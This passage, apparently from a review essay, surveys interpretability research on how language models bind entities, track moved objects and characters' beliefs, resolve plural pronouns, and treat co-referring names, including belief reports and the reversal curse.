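Order works well as a tag when there are only two or three entities. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested texts with up to twenty groups of entities and found that models also rely on two other methods. One of their examples reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". If the question is what Tim loves, a model could find "tea" in three ways:

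- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves what that group says he loves.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" to find the word bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which leads the model back to that word in the text.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with questions such as "Who loves tea?" These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. A search for a word marked with "tea" would not find "Tim". But the activation at the first "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". When the question mentions tea, the model can retrieve this pointer and use it to find the name.

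To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers prepared a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. This text asks what Ann loves. They took the activation at its last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the run on the original text. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer in the original text | Where the mechanism is strongest |
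|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam | first and last groups |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale | middle groups, if the answer comes last in its group |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie | middle groups, if the answer comes first in its group |

If the copied activation had no effect, the model would still answer "tea". But "pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the researchers might simply have copied that answer. To check, they tried a second text whose answer, "cod", does not appear in the original. The model did not say "cod" when they copied the activation from the chosen layer, but it did when they copied it from the next one. So the activation from the chosen layer contained something for the model to look up, not yet the answer.

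Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. They consistently found that, with twenty groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answers almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the position that the copied activation indicated, so the model apparently still had approximate information about position.

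The researchers then built a simple formula for the score $Y_i$ that a model gives to the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to the groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and each $w$ is a weight learned from data. The positional term $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also gives some support to neighbouring groups. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each support a single group, because $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for that group and 0 for all others.

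The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based only on exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability, which scored about 0.5. Removing the lexical term lowered the score to 0.75 when the answer came last in its group but made almost no difference when it came first. Removing the reflexive term lowered the score when the answer came first but made almost no difference when it came last.

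The positional mechanism weakened mainly because the lists contained more entities, not because the texts were longer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler to shorter lists until they were as long as the list of twenty, the results stayed close to those without filler. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this might explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

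Further evidence suggests that order and word identity are separate signals. Attention compares pairs of vectors to determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that the part of this comparison for order usually needs two or three dimensions, while the part for particular words needs nine or ten.

So models have both order tags and something closer to word associations, and the balance depends on the text. The lexical mechanism links "Ann" with "ale" in one text and with "pie" in another, based on the pairings in each text rather than on which words usually occur together. An order tag would probably be enough to keep two boxes apart in an instruction, but with twenty boxes, a model that relied on order alone would often confuse the tenth with its neighbours.

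### Two entities at one token

These studies mostly examine how a model finds the right entity among several, each described at its own tokens. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single activation can hold information about two entities at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B. Each prompt described eight fictional characters, with four sentences per character. Every description implied one of fifteen traits, such as bravery or patience, without naming it. The researchers recorded the activation at each sentence's full stop, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

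An ordinary probe would look for one pattern that means "patient". But the model might use one pattern when the current character is patient and another when the previous character was. The researchers therefore built a probe from several classifiers, which they call slots. At each full stop, it predicts the trait of every character so far. A router for each character decides how much weight to give each slot. At a given full stop, the predicted probabilities for character $e$ are

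$$p_e = \operatorname{softmax}\big(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_K z_K\big)$$

$K$ is the number of slots, $z_1$ contains the scores that the first slot gives to the fifteen traits, and $w_1$ is the weight that the character's router gives to that slot. The softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities. The probe received no information about what any slot was for.

With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time over all characters and tokens, compared with about 7% for guessing. A second slot raised accuracy to 47.0%, and four slots raised it to 56.3%. One slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the character just before. Their weights were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.11$), so the two slots read nearly independent directions in the activation. The probe did much worse on characters further back, except for the first, whose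 trait remained fairly easy to detect throughout.

The model uses the prior-entity slot to answer some questions about how two characters are related. In a list that includes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations at Bob's tokens also carry information about Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model who came after Alice and patched the activations of the characters who followed her, which moved the answer towards a different character. When they changed the prior-entity information at Bob's trait to conflict with "cool", the model became more likely to report that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

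Direct questions gave a different result. When the researchers asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or asked the model to name the tall character, patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer, but patching the information about her at Bob's tokens had almost no effect. A probe could read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model didn't use that copy of the information to answer these questions.

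*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports a similar gap in what it calls the verbalizable workspace. This workspace accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in a model's activations, but swapping concepts in it has a decisive effect. Intervening on the workspace did not change how the models assigned things to roles, although it had a narrow effect on what two of the three models output about roles. Control interventions did have an effect, so the method could detect one.

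Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences in which one word completes two statements:

> Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks.

The answer to the question of what Bob prepares is "drinks". People find this easy, but a model that processes text from left to right reaches "food" only after both names and both verbs. It then has to pair that word with Alice as the person preparing it and with Bob as the person consuming it.

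The models had to answer immediately. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, often made errors. The recent frontier models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. An accuracy of up to 75% isn't good evidence of success, because a model could reach it by recording one pairing for each object and guessing the other.

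The researchers included two controls. The first stated each fact in its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", and most models were almost perfect on it. The second put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets a model store one pairing at each name. Models also did substantially better on this control, even though two people still share one object. The difficulty therefore seems to come from storing two pairings at one token and retrieving them separately.

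How the frontier models do this is unknown, because Bogdan and Lindsey could test only the models' answers. The models might form one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", and store both at "food". They might put each name and its verb in a separate slot. Or they might avoid the problem by recording one pairing at "food" and the other at the full stop. Weaker models that can write out their reasoning before they answer may also be able to avoid it by restating the sentence as two, which gives each pairing its own token.

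## How a model follows pronouns, changes and beliefs

After the move in the running example, the key is in Box B, but the only sentence that describes its location still puts it in Box A. A model could produce "clé" in at least two ways. It could keep a running account of the situation, which psychologists call a situation model, and update it at the move, so that later activations represent Box A as empty and Box B as holding the key. Or it could leave the opening description unchanged, record that something moved, and combine the two only when it reaches a question about a box.

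### What a model records at the move

The probes that Tang and colleagues trained on CodeLlama-13B suggest that the model reconstructs a box's contents when asked about it, instead of keeping a running account. At the last token of the prompt, the probes could read the contents of the box in question but not a full inventory of all seven boxes. A running account might still exist elsewhere, so the researchers also probed the sentences about individual operations, such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The probes couldn't read the updated contents of the affected boxes there either.

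The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once the text names the box. If it instead applied the operations one by one through the layers at the last token, a box's earlier contents should be easiest to detect in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the researchers found no such order.

CodeLlama-13B is bad at this task, though. When it had to continue the text with no instructions or worked examples, it listed a box's exact contents at most 28.5% of the time, even when the researchers left out empty boxes. Probes gave similar results on Llama-3.1-70B, which is much better at tracking. With two worked examples, it was right 91.3% of the time after one operation on the box and 57.3% after seven. But the researchers probed its activations while it was only continuing the text, when its accuracy was between 26% and 56%. A model might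 represent the boxes' contents more accurately under conditions in which it does the task well.

Both models do record something about each operation as they process it. Tang and colleagues treat a move as a removal from one box and an addition to another. CodeLlama-13B uses one signal at the object to mark it as removed and another, mainly at the receiving box's number, to mark the addition. In the running example, these signals would be at "key" and "B".

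The removal mark has a flaw, because it applies to the object whichever box the text mentions. Taking an object out of one box made it a less likely answer even when the question was about another box. The original task hides this flaw, since no two boxes hold the same kind of object. The researchers therefore wrote three new tests, with 300 texts each, in which they expected the models to leave out an object that belongs in the answer:

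| Situation | Question | CodeLlama-13B leaves the object out | Llama-3.1-70B leaves the object out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. "Remove the pill from Box 0." | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

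Erasing the removal mark in a single layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, which is good evidence that the mark caused the failures. The pill test is the most informative because a person who read "Remove the hat from Box 0" might reasonably think the writer had named the wrong box, but nobody would conclude that the pill in Box 3 was gone. A state that meant "the pill has left Box 0" would have no effect on Box 3, so by the standards of conceptual role theory the removal mark doesn't have that content.

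Tang and colleagues could not trace how the last token uses the removal mark. It is therefore unclear how a model answers correctly in the running example, where the key has a removal mark but belongs in the answer for Box B.

### A swap that names no objects

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a change that mentions only boxes. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text says to swap the items of Box S and Box R, then asks what Box R contains. A model with a running account would pair Box R with the sock as soon as it had processed the swap. Oh and Demberg propose instead that the model keeps the original pairs, with their binding IDs, and changes only which tag it looks up. Let $r(k)$ be the tag that the model looks up for a question about the box with tag $k$. If the text swaps the contents of the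 boxes with tags $i$ and $j$, then

$$r(i) = j, \qquad r(j) = i, \qquad r(k) = k \text{ for any other tag } k$$

Box R has tag 0 and Box S has tag 1. The swap turns 0 into 1, so the model retrieves "sock".

Activation patching supports this proposal. Information about the sock went from its mention in the opening description to the answer without passing through an updated record for Box R. Information about the boxes began to matter mainly after the swap. Patching the full stop at the end of the swap sentence changed the answer for one box but did not transfer the whole new arrangement. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes, but an activation so close to the output may contain the answer itself. The limited effect at the full stop is better evidence, although a model could spread a record of the whole arrangement over several tokens.

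Attention at each layer consists of many heads, which work side by side and each give their own weights to earlier tokens. Oh and Demberg looked for the heads that matter for the swap by changing what one head passes to another. They then tested how often the right object scored highest among the candidates when only those heads were working normally:

| Model | Heads kept | Whole model | These heads only | Same number of random heads |
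|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

In Gemma2-9B, one group of these heads determines which part of the text the model gets the answer from. The researchers took this group's attention weights from another text, which lists Box S first, with an egg, and Box R second, with a tree. After the boxes' contents are swapped, Box R holds the egg, the first object in that text. Copying the weights into the original text greatly raised the score of "rabbit", which is the first object there but the right answer to neither text, so the heads had carried over the egg's place in the order rather than the egg itself.

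Changing the tag that these heads search for switched their main target in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Also changing the tags at the original objects and boxes, so that they matched the new search tag, mostly cancelled the effect. In the Llama models, changing the search tag had little effect, and the tags at the earlier tokens mattered more. Both changes had only weak effects in Gemma3-12B. The evidence that models match one tag with another therefore comes mostly from Gemma2-9B, although all four models relied on a small set of heads.

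### Whether the studies disagree

In both studies, models do most of the processing only when they reach the question. The mechanisms differ, which the differences between the tasks can explain. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names an object that the model can mark, but "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" doesn't, so the model has to redirect its search from one box to the other.

These findings conflict more clearly with a 2025 study by Li, Guo and Andreas, who fine-tuned small models on sequences of permutations. According to Tang and colleagues, those models did combine the changes step by step across layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that this was less necessary in their own models because each operation named its object. The swap experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since its models also combined the changes late when the operation named no object. Training a model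 specifically on long sequences of changes may matter more. BART and T5, whose activations reflected which beakers were empty, also differ in design because they process text in both directions.

### What a character believes

If Ann puts the key in Box A and leaves, and Ben then moves it to Box B, a model that follows the story should answer that the key is in Box B but that Ann thinks it is in Box A. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler kind of story in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant, where Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model is instructed to answer what Bob believes one of the containers holds, or "unknown" if he can't know.

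The researchers found that models rely on what they call lookbacks. A model copies one piece of information to two places: a token that holds something useful, where the copy serves as an address, and a later token, where it serves as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings over whatever is stored beside it. A library does something similar when it puts the same shelf mark in its catalogue and on a book. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a question about Bob's own container involves these steps:

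1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Bob" and at his container have order tags, which record that each was the first of its kind in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "beer" has copies of both tags, along with an order tag for the drink.
3. The question mentions Bob and his container, and copies of their tags reach the last token by about layer 34. Attention matches them with the copies at "beer" and retrieves the drink's order tag.
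4. The last token keeps this tag until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses it to retrieve the word "beer".

To test the last step, the researchers used an original story in which the right answer was "coffee", the second drink, and another story in which it was "tea", the first drink. They copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the original. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. "Beer" wasn't the right answer in either story, so the activation at those layers must have carried something like "the first drink" rather than a specific word.

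Other stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions," which means Bob also knows about the coffee. The model forms a tag at this sentence, which the researchers call a visibility ID. They used one story in which Bob could see Carla and one in which he couldn't, and tried to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only if they patched both, which suggests that the model was matching a pointer with an address. It is less certain what the model retrieves, but the results are consistent with Carla's order tag.

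At least in these stories, the model can store each drink once, with tags for its container and the person who poured it, and the visibility ID can determine whether a question about Bob leads to Carla's drink. The model therefore doesn't need separate records of the facts and Bob's beliefs.

The correct answer in these stories is always either what the container really holds or "unknown", so Bob can be ignorant but never believes anything false. The story about Ann and Ben is harder because the model would have to retrieve the key's old location for Ann and the new one for everybody else. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a separate set of stories, but their detailed evidence comes only from 80 restaurant stories that the model had answered correctly. They also warn against taking the results as evidence of conscious reasoning.

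Lookbacks fall between keeping a running account and reconstruction. The model has most of the structure in place before the question, but not the answer. Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing addresses in advance helps because the model can't predict which question will come. Resolving every possible question beforehand would be wasteful, but without any preparation the model would have nothing to search for at the last token.

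### How a pronoun finds one thing or two

The instruction to give the French word for "what is in it" also requires the model to connect "it" with Box B. If the user had also moved a coin and asked for the French words for "them", the model would need to find two things. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) examined plurals with texts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the next word could be "them" or a singular pronoun such as "her". They compared these texts with versions in which a bike replaced the sister, or "with" replaced "and".

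They identified three kinds of attention head in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model:

| Kind of head | Layer | What it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun interpretation | 13 | from "he" to "John", and from "her" to "Mary" |
| Plurality formation | 17 | from the last word to all of "Mary and her sister", but hardly to the sister after "with" |
| Pronoun selection | 23 | from the last word to "Mary" and "sister" if the pronoun is plural, or mainly to "Mary" if it is singular |

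When the researchers added "them" to the text, the interpretation head attended from it to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", most strongly to "sister" and "and". The plural pronoun therefore seems to lead back to the separate mentions rather than to a single token that stands for the pair. Information about the grouping may still be available before the pronoun, since patching the vectors that the selection heads read at "sister" made "them" much less likely. Patching those heads' query vectors at the last word had no effect.

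The model's preferences resemble those of human readers, who also find a plural pronoun more natural after "and" than after "with", and for two people than for a person and a thing. Replacing "and" with "with" reduced the probability of the plural pronoun, relative to the singular one, by 0.67. Replacing the second named person with an object such as a bike reduced it by 0.86. But the researchers chose verbs that don't suit objects, so the model might have avoided "them" with objects simply because people don't wave at bikes. The result for "with" doesn't have this problem, since both possible referents are still people.

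Most of these experiments examine how a model chooses a pronoun rather than how it interprets one that a user has typed. The attention pattern at "them" is relevant to interpretation, but the researchers didn't test whether changing it would change the model's answers about who "them" refers to. Gender also helps distinguish John from Mary, whereas Box A, Box B and the key could all be "it". The study therefore doesn't explain how a model settles on Box B.

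### Pronouns in other languages

These studies of heads and tags all used short English texts. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tests models on whole documents in 12 languages, with tasks about entities in eight of them. In one task, the model has to decide whether two marked expressions in a document, such as "mass strikes all around the world" and "it", refer to the same thing. To make this difficult, the researchers chose the pairs that don't refer to the same thing from an existing system's most plausible mistakes.

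Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 72.0 out of 100 in English and 59.1 in the other languages. With a few examples, it scored 75.4 and 72.9. Since the examples removed most of the gap, much of it probably came from unfamiliarity with the task rather than an inability to follow reference in those languages. GPT-4o mini had a larger gap even with examples, scoring 81.6 in English and 71.7 in the other languages.

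English was sometimes harder than the other languages. When asked which entity a document mentions most often, GPT-4o mini scored 35.0 in English and 42.4 in the other languages, and it and GPT-5 both reached around 60 in Czech. Bu and colleagues suggest that the English documents may be harder because they include speech as well as writing. Two human annotators outscored every model on all the English tasks, though they answered only 30 questions per task. These tasks don't require a model to update where something is, so they don't show whether it would follow the move to Box B as well in Czech as in English.

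### Comparison with people

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that people did worse than models at tracking objects in short stories. In one example, Lila tidies her room, puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to a drawer. The explicit version of the task was a question about the bookmark's final location. In the implicit version, people chose between two options, while the researchers checked which of two continuations a model gave a higher probability. In the correct continuation, Lila later takes the bookmark out of the drawer.

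The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After the researchers excluded people who scored below 50%, average accuracy was 75.3% on explicit questions and 79.3% on implicit ones. Explicit accuracy fell from 87.2% with a single object in one place to 65.0% with three objects and several moves. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, stayed close to 100% at every level.

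Smaller models also did well on the implicit task. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and Drożdż and Heilbron reported that the 410-million-parameter version performed at human level. Earlier studies with boxes had found reliable tracking only in much larger models with extensive training on code. Replacing the objects with made-up words such as "pothlard", or with unlikely ones such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models can't have relied on which objects usually go in which containers.

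In the OLMo 2 family, instruction tuning raised explicit accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points but didn't improve implicit accuracy overall, and it reduced the smallest model's implicit accuracy from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that base models can already track objects and that tuning helps them express this in answers. A base model's failure to say "clé" in response to the box instruction would therefore be weak evidence that it had lost track of the key.

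The stories may also be easier for models than the boxes because the questions are about where an object is. In the published examples, the right answer is always the last place the story connects with the object, so a model can find it from the object's latest mention. Working out what a box contains is harder, because the model has to collect every object that went in and leave out those that came out.

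People apparently had to answer from memory, while a model can attend to every earlier word when it answers. That would help explain why extra objects made the task harder for people but not for the largest models. It also means a language model could beat people at this task without a better situation model, or any situation model at all. A fairer comparison would let people reread the story and would include questions about what is in the drawer after several objects have been put in and taken out.

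## Whether a model treats two names for one thing alike

Each thing in the box and container tasks has a single name, but in ordinary requests a thing often has several. A user might write "Box B is the red one. Move the key to the red box", or ask about Pelé in one message and Edson Arantes do Nascimento in the next. Frege used sense to explain how two names for one thing can still differ, so a direct way to look for something like sense in a model is to change the name, keep the referent the same and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

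### Three patterns

Suppose a model has learned that Superman can fly and that Lois Lane believes he can. Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, and the model may or may not know it. Its answers about Clark Kent could follow one of three patterns:

| What the answers follow | "Can Clark Kent fly?" (model doesn't know the identity) | "Can Clark Kent fly?" (model knows the identity) | "Does Lois believe that Clark Kent can fly?" (model knows the identity) |
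|---|---|---|---|
| The referent | yes | yes | yes |
| The string | don't know | don't know | no |
| Something like sense | don't know | yes | no |

A model that follows the referent gives the same answer whichever name the question uses. This is an idealisation, since something would have to connect the two names. A model that follows the string stores what it learned about Superman under the word "Superman", so it can't use that information when asked about "Clark Kent", even if it can correctly answer whether they are the same man. Only the third pattern resembles Frege's sense, because the model treats the names differently only where a rational person could accept one sentence and doubt the other.

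A single question can't show which pattern a model follows. The string-following model correctly says that Lois doesn't believe Clark Kent can fly, but only because it never connected the name "Clark Kent" with flying. A good test needs to include a plain question and a belief report about the same two names, and to check whether the model knows that both names refer to one person.

### What a learner can get from assertions

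*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unit tests in Bender and Koller's Java example. Programmers mostly write tests that hold, such as `assert x == 3`, so code contains hints about which expressions have the same value. English has similar hints, in sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

Merrill and colleagues idealise these hints as an oracle that a learner can question as often as it likes. Let $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ be the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$ of language $L$. The oracle reports whether two expressions have the same value there:

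$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner uses the oracle to build a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which can't consult the oracle, then decides from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If the second procedure is always right, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

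This is always possible if the language has strong transparency, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Arithmetic is an example, since "2 + 2" is 4 wherever it occurs. The proof describes a learner that goes through all strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that the oracle equates with the expression. It represents the expression by that string's place in the order. "2 + 2" and "4" get the same number because the search stops at the same string for both.

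For each expression, this learner stores only which others have the same value. It therefore fits the first pattern and does not represent sense, which causes no errors in a strongly transparent language.

A second theorem shows that emulation can be impossible when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of Python-based languages that differ only in a hidden number $M$, which may be infinite. Each program defines a function `leq()` that checks whether a number $n$ is less than $M$. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second procedure can detect when they have the same value.

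If $M$ is infinite, they always agree. But the learner has to stop at some point, say after trying values of $n$ up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if $M$ were 1,001, so it would have built the same representations. Those representations can't be right for both languages, because `leq()` is false in the second language once $n$ reaches 1,001.

Merrill and colleagues note that their definition allows no errors, and that a learner could find $M$ quickly if $n$ had an upper limit. A person with only the oracle would also fail. The theorem shows that assertions don't always determine meaning, but it gives no reason to think that people can learn from them what models can't. Merrill and colleagues suspect that natural language is harder still, but say that they have proved nothing about it.

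### Why belief reports break transparency

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) connected this work with opaque contexts such as "Lois Lane believes ... is a hero", where "Superman" and "Clark Kent" produce sentences with different values even though the two names have the same value on their own.

They prove that a compositional language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent. In a compositional language, the value of a sentence is some function $f$ of the values of its parts. Let $l$ and $r$ be the words to the left and right of the name, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two names. If the language were strongly transparent, every part would keep its ordinary value inside the sentence, so

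$$[\![l\,e_1\,r]\!] = f([\![l]\!], [\![e_1]\!], [\![r]\!]) = f([\![l]\!], [\![e_2]\!], [\![r]\!]) = [\![l\,e_2\,r]\!]$$

The middle step holds because the two names have the same value. But then the two sentences also have the same value, so the context isn't opaque.

Frege faced the same conflict and kept compositionality. On his view, "Superman" in a belief report stands for the name's usual sense instead of the man. That gives up strong transparency, since the name stands for different things in different sentences. The theorem doesn't imply that models can't learn belief reports, because some languages without strong transparency can still be emulated. For example, a learner could emulate a finite language by going through every case.

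### Tests on older models

Wu and colleagues then trained small networks from scratch on a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". Each line of training text equated two formulas with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). No line had T or F alone on one side, so the training text never gave a formula's value directly. In a second version of the language, "not T" also reversed the value of certain other Ts in the formula, which removed strong transparency.

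One network predicted the next symbol, as GPT-2 does. The other filled in blanks using the symbols on both sides, as RoBERTa does. A probe had to say whether two new formulas had the same truth value. The researchers also tested the networks directly by comparing the probabilities they gave to T and F in a slot that only one of them could correctly fill. Chance was 50% on both tests:

| Network | Strongly transparent? | Simple probe | Direct test |
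|---|---|---|---|
| Next symbol | yes | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Next symbol | no | 79.9% | 91.1% |
| Fill in blanks | yes | 50.1% | 95.4% |
| Fill in blanks | no | 49.5% | 50.4% |

Both networks learned the transparent language, and both did worse without transparency. Success also depended on the training text including $b = a$, $a = a$ and $b = b$ whenever it included $a = b$. Without the lines that equated a formula with itself, probes of the next-symbol network stayed at chance. Ordinary text doesn't systematically include such statements, for example "Superman is Superman".

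For English, Wu and colleagues paired a name with a description instead of another name, such as "Lao" with "the official language of Laos". They kept only pairs that the model could complete correctly, a rough check that it had the information that both refer to the same thing. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that he was the first person in space.

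A probe on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large separated the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it could do so just by detecting verbs like "wants". The researchers therefore joined the clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the expression in only one of them. The verbs then no longer distinguished the pairs, and accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. Fine-tuning the models on up to 10,000 examples made no difference, but with more examples both approached 100%.

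These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are far behind current ones. They are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the logic experiment, the fill-in-the-blank network scored at chance with the simple probe even though it had learned the language, scoring 95.4% when tested directly. The English experiment used only simple probes and a comparison of how similar the sentences' vectors were, so it could have missed the same kind of knowledge.

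The labels are debatable too. "She wants to meet the first person in space" can also mean that she wants to meet a particular man, however she thinks of him. Philosophers call this the *de re* reading, and the swap is harmless on it. On the *de dicto* reading, the description is part of what she wants. Wu and colleagues themselves expect that people without training would often judge such pairs equivalent.

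Later tests asked models about such sentences directly, and the models made errors in both directions. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) describes an informal test of several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. All of them accepted replacing "the capital of Spain" with "Madrid" in a report of Maria's thoughts, so that the report had her thinking that "Madrid was not always Madrid". The paper attributes this to neural networks being "purely extensional", meaning that they deal only with what words refer to.

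But *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) reports that models of that time had most trouble with *de re* readings, which should have been easy for a system that tracked only referents. The models tended to invent extra conditions for the *de re* answer to meet. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since the models and tasks differed, but together they make it unlikely that the mistakes come from a general inability to go beyond referents. Models that hadn't learned when one term can replace another could make both kinds of mistake.

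### Facts that a model can retrieve in only one direction

A model can also treat a name and a description of the same person differently outside belief reports. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described one such case, which they called the reversal curse. Suppose a model is trained on a sentence about a made-up celebrity, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". It can then answer when asked what Daphne Barrington directed, but often can't when asked who directed the film.

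The reversal curse doesn't reflect a difference in sense. Anyone who understands and accepts "Daphne Barrington is the director" will also accept "The director is Daphne Barrington". Both sentences contain the same name and description, with the same senses, in a different order. The curse mainly affects what a model learns in training. Models use information in the prompt much more flexibly, so a user who writes "Box B is the red one" is less likely to encounter the problem.

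More recent work suggests that the cause is the order of words in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to test whether the failures come from word order or from not understanding inverse relations, such as "husband of" and "wife of". Forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical when training included both orders, and the paper found that understanding was not the problem.

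Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined which part of training determines whether a model can recall facts in reverse. They taught models most facts in both directions and the rest only in the forward direction, then asked about the rest in reverse. Models given ordinary next-word training got almost no answers right. On the made-up celebrities, BERT-Large, which learns by filling in blanks, got 86.4% right. Gemma-3 4B, which normally predicts the next word, got 45.0% right after the researchers preceded each full training sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out.

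In both cases, the model sometimes had to produce the name with the description in view, as the reverse question requires. When the researchers never blanked out the name, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, dispute the idea that next-word models are bound to fail at reversal tasks. By changing the fine-tuning data, they raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on these tasks from near zero to 50%. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse.

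A model that answers in both directions might still store the fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations just before the model gave the missing name or description, and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also trained a probe on the differences between activations, but it couldn't reliably tell a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. For Gemma, the probe couldn't tell even unrelated facts apart. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions separately, though they allow that a more complicated, nonlinear connection could exist.

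Some of the distance between the activations is unavoidable, since the model is about to output "Daphne Barrington" in one case and the film in the other. The activations could be far apart at that point even if both answers came from a single record. A better test would be to change the fact in one direction and then ask about it in the other.

Reversal tests also need relations that have an inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". If Daphne Barrington is a director, it doesn't follow that a director is Daphne Barrington, and a model that answers as if it did is wrong.

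### Recall under other names

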